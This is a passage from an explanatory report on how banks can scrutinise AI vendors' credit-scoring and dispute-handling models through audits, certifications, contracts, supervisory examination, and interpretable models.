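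The bank also needs to check how the auditor treated subcontractors and what period the audit covered. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor leaves out subcontractors' controls, so a report on the dispute assistant could exclude the company that runs the language model. If the audit period ended in June, the vendor may cover the months since then with a "bridge letter", in which its own managers state that nothing important has changed.

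ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, a vendor must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. It chooses controls from a list and explains its choices in a "statement of applicability". A certification body normally checks the vendor every year and renews the certificate after three years.

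Kim and colleagues group ISO/IEC 42001 with tools that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. They also discuss the distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system can do. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is a process audit. The bank should ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, because a vendor's valid certificate could cover its chatbot business but not its credit scores.

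**Model cards and system cards.** Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in a 2019 paper. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended use, test results, how those results differ between groups, and known limitations. A system card covers a whole product, including its filters and other safeguards.

The model card is the only document in the table that normally covers accuracy. A good one for the credit score would give the expected default rate in each band and the years the loans came from, which the bank could compare with its own records. But the vendor picks the tests, and usually nobody outside checks them. For example, Epic's published figures for its sepsis model were much better than those outside researchers found.

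Voluntary disclosure is also very uneven. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Writer scored 72 out of 100 and AI21 Labs 66, both behind IBM. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, although all three publish model or system cards, some very long. The assistant vendor is more likely to rent its language model from one of those three than from IBM, so the bank may receive a hundred pages about the model's safety tests and still not learn what data its developer trained it on.

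A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a product, so that a customer can check whether the product contains a package with a newly discovered flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's updated standard asks vendors to list every component, including borrowed code. Two researchers say today's tools cannot produce such a list (Pape, 2026, *Bank tech vendors need to start writing nutrition labels*).

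Versions of this list for AI also include models and datasets. Such a list would be more useful for the dispute assistant than for the credit score, because it could give the bank the name and version of the language model. The bank might discover that three of its vendors rent the same model. The bank would not learn how the assistant behaves, since two vendors can build very different products from identical components.

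### What the law makes vendors disclose

A legal duty to inform buyers helps most where the buyer has little bargaining power. The European Union's AI Act classes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must give customers instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could cause harm, and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training data.

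If our bank lent in the EU, the law would therefore entitle it to most of what a good model card contains. But the score vendor would still write the instructions, and the Act lets providers of credit scoring systems assess their own compliance without an outside body.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which applied first, from August 2025. The company behind such a model must give documentation to firms that build products on it, including the model's capabilities and limitations, its architecture and number of parameters, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. It must also publish a summary of the training content. The assistant vendor would receive the fuller documentation, but the bank would have no right to it unless the bank built the model into its own system. Resolving card disputes is probably not a high-risk use either, so the bank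 could not demand the instructions it would get for the credit score, which it already finds easier to test.

US hospitals got a similar right under a health department rule on certified health-record software. From January 2025, developers that supplied predictive tools with this software had to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These included its intended patients, uses to avoid, inputs, training data, steps to make it fair, performance measures, and update schedule. Developers could mark some attributes as unavailable, including details of any validation on outside data.

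Source attributes might have prompted hospitals to ask harder questions about the Epic sepsis model, especially if the entry for outside validation was blank. But the attributes might not have revealed that the score rose after a doctor ordered antibiotics, because a developer can truthfully report an AUC without mentioning when it took the scores. In December 2025 the department proposed to remove these requirements as part of a wider cut to its certification rules, so hospitals cannot count on having them.

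### Contract terms behind a statement

The bank is seldom entitled to compensation just because a document or disclosure is wrong. For that it needs a warranty, a contractual promise that something is true or will happen. Software vendors commonly promise that a product will work substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation contains no performance figures, the vendor can hardly break that promise, so the bank should try to get the expected default rates written into the documentation.

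Even a good warranty may cover little of the buyer's loss. In the earlier example, the bank's low-scoring borrowers produced 70 more defaults than the vendor's figures implied, which would cost the bank $350,000 at $5,000 per default. Vendors often limit their liability to a year's fees. If the bank pays $80,000 a year, it could recover at most $80,000 under such a limit. The warranty also does nothing for applicants who were wrongly turned away because of the score. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency guidance on third party relationships*, it doesn't reduce the bank's legal duties either.

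An audit right lets the bank, or someone it hires, inspect the vendor. Vendors sometimes specify that a current SOC 2 report satisfies this right, so the bank gets only a document it would have received anyway. A more useful clause would let the bank run test cases at no extra charge and demand an inspection after a serious failure, such as a pattern of wrongly rejected claims.

A notice clause requires the vendor to warn customers before it changes the model. Sixty days' notice is most useful if the bank can also test the new version on past applicants before the vendor withdraws the old one. The assistant vendor can pass on only the warnings it gets from the model company, so the bank should ask what the contract between those two companies says about notice. The bank should also check any promise not to train on customers' messages, because some vendors reserve the right to reuse data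 in "aggregated" or "de-identified" form.

Because a small bank may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, it would gain more from terms that a whole industry agreed on.

### The FDIC-backed plan and the new council

The FDIC explored creating a standards body for bank vendors under former chair Jelena McWilliams, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Mulls Standards Body to Streamline Bank-FinTech Oversight* (2026). In March 2025 the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards, an industry group, released the STARC framework, with an initial 54 standards in six areas of risk management and compliance, according to the American Fintech Council (2025). Fintech companies can be certified as meeting these standards. In the ICBA's *STARC framework for bank fintech risk management*, the chief payments officer of a $2.1 billion Missouri bank says this "de-risks the program" for banks. Her remark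 is an endorsement, not evidence that certified companies fail less often. The coalition and three trade groups later recommended changes to how banks manage vendor risk in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026).

*Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the FDIC had revived its idea of certifying technology providers that pass voluntary checks, and was in early talks with trade groups about a body to do so. Under a draft term sheet dated 21 July, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), the organisation (BISDO) would write or adopt standards, and independent assessors would examine vendors and individual products against them. A certification programme called Risk-Assessed, Manageable Partnerships (RAMP) would use the assessors' reports to decide whether to issue a certificate.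 A registry would list each certificate's scope, dates and status. Participation would be voluntary for banks and vendors, and a bank could still use a vendor that had no certificate.

The drafters list models among the products that could be certified but do not mention AI. Assessors could use methods ranging from standard questionnaires to software testing and "technical validation", with help from university laboratories if needed. A certificate for the credit score could therefore cover accuracy, if someone wrote a standard for it. PYMNTS lists possible subjects that include cybersecurity, business continuity, consumer compliance and complaint handling, but not model accuracy. The bank would learn little more about its score from a certificate limited to those subjects than from a SOC 2 report. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships*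 (2026) also asks whether BISDO would have the expertise and agility to certify the newest technologies.

Under the draft, examiners would accept a certificate as due diligence when a bank takes on a vendor, and agencies would take no adverse action over that decision. The bank would remain exposed only for how it managed the vendor afterwards. The certificates would not be a safe harbour, meaning a guarantee against action by regulators. PYMNTS reported that the law firm Ballard Spahr warned this could give banks less reason to rely on them, but the draft offers more protection than that warning suggests. If the final terms keep this protection, banks will have a good reason to want certified vendors even if the certificates are uninformative.

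According to Clark Hill, the FDIC was working with seven trade groups, including the American Bankers Association, and would probably provide seed funding. Reports suggested that the OCC would join, but the Federal Reserve had not indicated whether it would. The drafters had not decided who would sit on the board, how to keep assessors independent, or how to divide the costs between membership dues and fees.

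The Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, a voluntary body with much the same purpose, was launched in November 2026. It aims to streamline assessments of technology service providers to the financial sector (Jaeger, 2026, *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology*). The American Fintech Council announced that it was a founding member in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. That group was also one of the seven working with the FDIC, so the new council may be the FDIC plan under another name. The new council's remit is broad enough to cover both of our bank's vendors. But an assessment of a provider does not necessarily cover its models, so a buyer should check which of the two any certificate covers.

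### Where certificates stop

In *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, Mittal (2026) argues that the FDIC plan is valuable but limited, because certification cannot account for the specific risks that arise when two companies work together.

The dispute assistant shows how such a risk could arise. Suppose it does well when assessors test it with clear transaction records. Our bank's old card system, however, cuts merchants' names to eight letters. The assistant reads out a shortened name, the customer says she has never heard of the shop, and the assistant treats an ordinary purchase as fraud. The fault comes from how the bank has connected the two systems, even though the assistant works as certified and the card system works as it has for twenty years.

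BISDO's drafters accept this limit. They would leave each bank to check integration, fitness for purpose and effects on customers, and argue that banks would have more time for these checks if they spent less time on repetitive questionnaires. This is a fair answer for a bank with a competent validator. A bank that wants certificates because it has nobody to examine vendors may have nobody to examine the integration either. It would still be safer with the certificate, provided its managers didn't take it as proof that the bank's own checks had been done.

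### Who pays the auditor

A vendor that pays for its own examination can switch examiners if it dislikes the result. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen half of the 473 factories studied, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

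Under the old rules, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment does not show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Pollution can also be measured again by a second person, whereas two honest auditors could disagree about whether a vendor has an adequate process for managing AI risk, which makes a lenient opinion harder to detect.

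Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but with much more supervision. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work. Congress then restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients and created a board to inspect audits. The board's staff estimated that 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 had a serious deficiency, usually that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The board does not inspect SOC 2 work, which is overseen mainly through the accounting profession's own peer reviews and by state licensing boards.

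Certificates of compliance have failed in more than one way. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck them every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks, and TRUSTe settled. The economist Benjamin Edelman had earlier found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He attributed this to adverse selection, in which the companies that most need to look respectable have the strongest reason to buy a seal that is easy to get.

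A certificate can also give false comfort even when no one cheats. Consumer Finance Monitor compares the FDIC plan with the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, whose standards have become widely accepted in payments. Target was certified as meeting the card industry's standard in September 2013, according to its chief executive. Within three months, thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from the company.

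Credit ratings are a closer warning for RAMP, because regulators relied on them. Companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and a high rating let banks and other investors hold the securities on easier terms. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest does not fully explain the downgrades, because the agencies' models had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. But investors had a reason to want a high rating whether or not it was informative, and issuers could shop around for an agency that would give one.

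If examiners accept RAMP certificates as the draft describes, vendors could have the same reason to look for lenient assessors. BISDO could reduce this risk by assigning assessors itself, paying them from pooled fees and having a second team repeat some of their tests, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

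## Position four: regulators should examine the vendor

Vendors choose whether to pay for a certificate and which of their systems the auditor sees. Supporters of the fourth position want a public authority to examine the vendor instead, because the law can force a vendor to open its records even if its customers have no bargaining power. US bank supervisors have had this power since 1962, and the European Union and Britain have recently created their own versions. So far, examiners have used these powers mainly to check whether a service is secure and will keep running, not whether a model makes good decisions.

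### Many buyers and few vendors

In 2022 the three largest core providers served more than 70% of US depository institutions, and the largest served 42%. The OCC cited these survey figures in a November 2025 Federal Register notice, *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement with Core Service Providers*. A small bank can hardly threaten to leave its provider when it has few alternatives and would have to move every account.

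Core providers now depend on an even smaller group of AI companies. Fiserv chose OpenAI, FIS chose Anthropic and Jack Henry chose Google, according to *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions* (Pape, 2026). A bank may therefore rely on one of these AI companies without a contract with any of them.

One vendor's failure can hit many firms at once. In late 2023, a ransomware attack on a single technology company caused outages at about 60 US credit unions. A faulty model could spread harm as widely and attract less attention. If an update to a credit score wrongly lowered the scores of 1% of applicants, a bank with 2,000 applicants a year would have about 20 such cases, too few for its validator to notice, but 1,000 such banks would have 20,000 in total.

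A supervisor is best placed to find such a fault. The vendor has the scores and the banks have the repayment records, and a supervisor with power over both could combine them. The District of Columbia's insurance department did something similar when it collected data from 23 car insurers.

### The Bank Service Company Act

The Bank Service Company Act lets a US bank's federal supervisor examine certain work the bank outsources as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Act covers sorting cheques, posting interest, mailing statements, and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar functions. Credit scoring is statistical work and handling card disputes looks clerical, so the supervisor could probably examine both of our bank's vendors.

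The company behind the dispute assistant's language model is a harder case, because the bank has no contract with it. The Act applies to services that a bank causes others to perform for it "by contract or otherwise". An agency could argue that this wording covers a subcontractor on which the whole product depends. The model company could reply that it rents a general-purpose tool to a software firm and performs no banking service for anyone.

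The agencies have not settled whether AI vendors are subject to examination. In its Federal Register notice, the OCC listed AI among the essential functions that third parties provide to banks. It reminded providers that "certain services" are subject to examination but did not specify which ones. There is precedent for examining general-purpose technology companies. In 2019 Federal Reserve examiners inspected an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia, where, according to the Wall Street Journal, they could read some documents only on Amazon's laptops.

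Four trade groups discussed the Act in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), after a meeting with banks, current and former regulators, and vendors including Anthropic and Fiserv. They think many obstacles to using the Act are questions of priority rather than law. If the agencies decide that the Act doesn't reach far enough, the groups want them to say so plainly to Congress.

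The three federal banking agencies examine the largest providers jointly through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), and state agencies may take part. The FFIEC's 2012 *Administrative Guidelines* bar the agencies from charging a vendor for a joint examination. Examiners rate the vendor's internal audits, management, how it develops or buys systems, and how it delivers its services. They might confirm that a credit-score vendor tests every update before release but not check whether the score predicts default.

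The Act allows more than that. Since supervisors may review a model that a bank built, they could also review one that a vendor runs for the bank. The trade groups encourage regulators to cover model risk management when they examine service providers, which suggests that examiners seldom do so now. Examiners would also lack a detailed standard for the dispute assistant, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

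The examination report has an open part, which the vendor's existing client banks can read, and a confidential part for the agencies. A bank choosing between two score vendors cannot see either vendor's report, so it may learn of examiners' criticisms only after it has signed a contract. The OCC asked in its notice whether banks should see reports earlier, perhaps under a non-disclosure agreement and in read-only software.

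It is also unclear what action the agencies can take once they find a problem. The trade groups say it is unresolved whether an agency can send a nonbank vendor a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice it uses to tell a bank to fix something.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a separate power to examine banks' service providers for compliance with consumer law, including the rules against discrimination in lending. This power comes closest to what an applicant harmed by a credit score would want, but in April 2025 the bureau told its staff to halve its examinations.

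Credit unions have less protection. Congress gave their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), authority over vendors in 1998 to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, and let it expire at the end of 2001. The NCUA has repeatedly asked for it back. For now, the NCUA can ask vendors to cooperate, but they may refuse. The three largest core providers serve around half of credit unions, according to American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*. The same company can therefore face compulsory examination of its work for banks but only voluntary review of its work for credit unions.

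### What banks told the OCC about their core providers

Before issuing its 2025 notice, the OCC talked informally with community banks. Some complained that core providers use non-disclosure agreements to stop information about prices, services and contract terms from circulating. They also described fees for access to their own data, limits on using other vendors' products, and bills so long and confusing that staff spent many hours finding repeated errors. In a poll the OCC cited, institutions rated their core providers' effectiveness at 2.78 out of 5. Other banks described good relationships with providers that took requests for new services and let other vendors' software connect easily.

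In the public comments, First Seacoast Bank warned that vendors sometimes add AI to products without banks' knowledge, creating "unknown risk", according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs and Community Banks Tell OCC to Open the Data Pipes*. A bank cannot validate a model it doesn't know it is using, but an examiner at the vendor could ask for a list of every product that contains AI.

The American Bankers Association (ABA), the banks' main trade group, urged regulators to consider expanding direct examinations of vendors and publishing more about core providers' performance, including outages. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the group had earlier asked regulators to examine whether providers were ready to help banks comply with the law, and to strengthen requirements for resilience testing and incident reporting. For AI models, the ABA preferred industry standards for areas such as training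 data, validation and bias testing, with regulators' support, and did not ask regulators to start judging vendors' models themselves.

Fiserv replied that it already undergoes annual examinations as a "Significant Service Provider" under the Act, and that such oversight is "virtually unmatched across the financial services sector". This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that nobody supervises core providers. But it also means that years of examinations had not given banks the transparency they wanted, perhaps partly because examiners were looking at other things. The OCC asked, for example, how its ratings of vendors could better reflect billing errors.

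On 11 September 2026 the three banking agencies and the NCUA issued a joint statement on core providers, along with proposed new guidance on third-party risk. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list the statement as "Risk-Based Supervision of Certain Services Provided by Core Providers to Community Banking Organizations". The regulators acknowledged the problem of vendors' secrecy, as Campbell reported, and planned more oversight of core providers. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) emphasises banks' dependence on vendors, since a plan to leave a vendor is of little use if the bank cannot afford to carry it out.

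The statement is about core providers rather than AI vendors, and it is not a rule. It could still affect AI that core providers build into their own products, but it would probably make no difference to the seller of a stand-alone credit score.

### Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It gives these buyers rights against their vendors and gives regulators powers over the most important vendors.

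A financial firm's technology contracts must state where the vendor will process data, whether it may subcontract important work, and what help it will give after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the firm, an auditor it appoints, and its supervisor inspect the vendor and copy relevant documents. Several banks can share one audit, which helps small banks. If our bank were in the EU and used the purchased score for all its consumer loans, it would have a strong claim to these rights. The vendor could still argue that its scoring formula has nothing to do with operational resilience.

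The EU's three financial supervisory authorities decide which vendors are "critical" for the whole financial sector. They begin with registers in which every financial firm lists its technology contracts. Then they consider how much damage a vendor's failure would do, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the vendor would be to replace. A vendor has six weeks to object before the authorities decide.

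The authorities published their first list of 19 companies in November 2025. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and the core provider FIS. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, although some of the listed cloud companies also sell access to language models.

One of the three authorities becomes each critical vendor's lead overseer and may demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. If the vendor refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the vendor's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

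The overseer has less power to make the vendor fix problems. It issues recommendations, and the vendor has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. The overseer assesses security, availability, continuity, data integrity, incident handling and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. It does not test whether a credit score is accurate or fair.

Some participants in the American trade groups' meeting considered DORA too prescriptive, especially about subcontractors. They wanted regulators to put pressure on vendors without giving banks more to do. DORA puts pressure on vendors but also gives banks more paperwork, which a bank may find worthwhile in exchange for audit rights it could never have negotiated.

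### Britain's critical third parties regime

In Britain the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, usually on the recommendation of financial regulators. It can do so only if a failure or disruption at the company could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the services the company supplies to financial firms.

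Under rules that took effect in January 2025, a designated company must map the people, technology and suppliers behind those services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, report major incidents and assess itself every year. Regulators can commission an expert review and, in serious cases, restrict what the company sells to financial firms. Like DORA, the regime concerns resilience and security, so a language model that rejected valid claims but ran without interruption would not obviously breach any of these rules.

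In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies, and urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers that matter most to finance.

The table shows how the three regimes would apply to the companies behind our bank's two products.

| Company | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
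|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score vendor | The agencies probably could examine it, but may not choose a small vendor | The bank and its supervisor have audit rights if the score supports an important function | Only if the Treasury designates it |
| Dispute assistant vendor | Probably, with the same doubt about priority | The same audit rights, if the bank classes dispute handling as important | Only if the Treasury designates it |
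| Language-model company | Unsettled | Overseers can examine it if they list it as critical | Only if the Treasury designates it |
| Large cloud host | Yes, at least for its services to banks | Yes, if it is on the critical list | Only if the Treasury designates it |

### Regulators who do examine models

A government can examine a vendor's model as well as its computers. Florida has examined vendors' hurricane models since the 1990s. Insurers use these models to estimate storm losses when they set home insurance rates, and most buy them from a few specialist vendors. A state commission sends experts in meteorology, engineering, statistics, actuarial science and computing to the vendor's offices, where they check the model against published standards. The commission discusses trade secrets in closed session and then votes on whether the model is acceptable for rate filings.

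One examination serves every insurer in the state, and no insurer has to see the code. The same approach could work for a credit score, which also has a narrow purpose and a measurable outcome. It would be harder to apply to the dispute assistant, because the examiner and the vendor would need to agree on what counts as a correct answer. The model company might also replace the model before the examiner had finished.

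### Capacity, secrecy and reach

Examiners may not have the time or skill for this work. The Federal Reserve Board planned in late 2025 to cut its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026, and examiners who specialise in security may never have validated a model. The trade groups answer that more than 4,000 banking organisations already face similar problems with priorities and resources, and have much smaller economies of scale and less bargaining power than the agencies. They add that only a handful of cloud companies and model developers matter to most of the banking system. This argument is persuasive for those companies, but it doesn't help a bank whose score comes from one of hundreds of small specialists, which regulators would rarely reach.

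The trade groups suggest that banks report vendors that refuse reasonable requests, so that the agencies can use patterns of refusal to decide whom to examine. They expect some vendors to cooperate more just because the agencies have made clear they are willing to use the Act. They do not recommend relying on the Act immediately, but the threat would probably become less effective if the agencies never carried it out.

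Secrecy limits what buyers gain from an examination. Regulators keep findings confidential partly so that vendors will speak candidly and attackers will not learn of weaknesses. A confidential examination can protect a bank if the vendor fixes the fault, but the bank cannot adjust its own controls for a fault it does not know about. European supervisors must tell financial firms about the risks identified in an overseer's recommendations, and British rules require designated companies to share test results and a summary of their self-assessment with customers. US regulators could adopt either practice without publishing whole reports. Fiserv opposes a public database of complaints, arguing that it could expose confidential information and distort competition.

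Banks might also relax their own checks if they know a regulator has visited the vendor. British rules forbid designated companies from suggesting that their status means regulators have endorsed them. That should prevent misleading advertising, but a busy validator might still assume an endorsement. The risk is greater because examiners look mainly at resilience, so a bank that relied on their work would skip checks of the model that nobody else had done.

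Regulators may also lack jurisdiction, since many vendors operate from another country. European firms may use a critical vendor based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. The lead overseer can inspect premises abroad only if the vendor consents and the local authorities do not object. If a vendor builds its product on a model that anyone can download, the model's developer may have no business relationship with the financial sector for a regulator to oversee.

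If regulators cannot make a vendor change, they can restrict its customers' use of it. Under DORA, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of a critical vendor that has not addressed serious risks. Such an order would be hardest on banks with no alternative vendor, and those banks most need the regulator's help.

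## Position five: high-stakes decisions should not rest on models the buyer cannot inspect

Even without a regulator's order, a buyer can choose to base important decisions only on models it can inspect. The best-known argument for this is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that decisions that deeply affect people's lives should rest on models simple enough to understand from the start, not on black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

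She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to follow or if a company keeps it secret. A vendor's credit score may be a short formula that is only secret, in which case the vendor could solve the problem by showing the bank the formula. The language model behind the dispute assistant is both secret and too complicated to follow.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that deep neural networks often do no better than simple methods such as logistic regression on well-prepared structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or missed payments. She calls the common belief that a complicated model must be more accurate a myth, at least for such data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by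 at most 1%. The team gained much more from using models it could read, which helped it find and correct errors in the data.

Rudin's main example of a vendor model is COMPAS, a proprietary product that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She says a model of three if-then rules, based mainly on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. COMPAS's longer questionnaire also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 5% of five-item ones.

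COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it.

Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect explanation could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the user cannot tell which one. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may name the wrong causes. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all. It does use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race and could explain ProPublica's result. An auditor who relies on an outsider's explanation could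 therefore wrongly accuse a vendor or wrongly clear it.

Rudin accepts that some fields may need a black box, but she had not come across one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and financial risk. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, reports that during California's 2018 wildfires, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's public air quality index with a proprietary model bought from an outside company. Her earlier paper mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

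These cases show that simple models can match complex ones, but Rudin picked them, and most come from outside lending. The nearest test in lending was a 2018 contest. The credit-scoring company FICO invited researchers to explain a black box trained on home equity loans. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and judged it about as accurate as the complex models they had tried. A national lender with millions of loans and hundreds of variables might find a bigger difference in accuracy between simple and complex models.

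### A score the bank can read

Suppose our bank builds a score with five factors and approves anyone who gets at least 80 points. The table shows how the bank scores one applicant, who has never missed a payment but has a short credit history and has used 80% of her card limits.

| Factor | Her points | Most available | Average among applicants who barely passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
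| Missed payments in the past two years | 40 | 40 | 32 | 33 |
| Share of card limits in use | 5 | 30 | 17 | 18 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Time at current address | 2 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 67 | 120 | 82 | 90 |

A loan officer can check this arithmetic by hand. If the applicant paid down her cards to between 30% and 70% of their limits, she would earn 18 points instead of 5 and reach exactly 80. The officer can also see that the score leaves out the applicant's income, and can consider it separately.

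For the same applicant, the vendor's hidden model returns a score of 641, below the bank's cut-off of 660, with two reason codes: length of credit history and recent applications for credit. The second code is odd, because she has made only one recent application. The bank cannot tell whether that application lowered her score or the software reported the wrong code. To find out what would get her approved, the bank would have to send the vendor altered copies of her application and see which ones pass.

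### Reasons for refusing credit

US lending law has a counterpart to Rudin's argument. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her how to get them. It cannot just say that her score was too low.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives an applicant must accurately describe factors it actually scored and include every principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

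The CFPB accepts several ways of using a score to choose the reasons for a denial. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who barely passed. Our applicant fell 12 points short on card use and 10 on the age of her oldest account, so card use ranks first. Another is to compare her with all applicants. She then falls 15 points short on account age and 13 on card use, so the order reverses. Even a fully readable score therefore doesn't give a single correct ranking of reasons, though both methods pick the same two here.

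Copying the vendor's reason codes into the refusal letter may not be enough. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score they used, but doing so does not satisfy the duty to give the reasons for the refusal. If the score is inconclusive and a loan officer then declines the applicant, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

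The CFPB applied these rules to AI in a circular published in the Federal Register (2022). It concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

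The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed lenders that tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If a lender uses a model and rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be an inadequate reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, it would probably have to say more than "purchasing history", perhaps by naming the type of shop.

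This legal argument is narrower than Rudin's. Under it, a lender may use a model that nobody can read if the lender can reliably find the reasons for each refusal. A hospital cannot rely on the argument at all. Employers, landlords and insurers that use consumer reports have duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit applies only to creditors. The dispute assistant falls under a different rule, which requires card issuers to explain why they rejected a customer's billing-error claim.

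### Where the circulars stand now

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars, which were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau wrote that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page still lists both circulars.

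The duty to give reasons remains. The circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements, and most of their reasoning is quoted from the regulation and its official interpretation, which are still in force. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One change removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination may now depend more on the reasons in her letter.

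A bank that cannot find the reasons for its lending decisions still risks breaking the law, though a federal regulator is less likely to pursue it. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warns that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted the positions in withdrawn guidance. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

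States are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A bank that buys scores from a vendor will need a complete list of the inputs. It won't need the formula to comply, but some vendors don't currently provide a complete list.

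Congress could instead loosen the rules for AI in finance. Common Cause and eight other groups (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that a section of the pending Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would let firms test AI under sweeping exemptions from financial services laws. They fear the section could weaken protections such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Do explanation tools find the real reasons?

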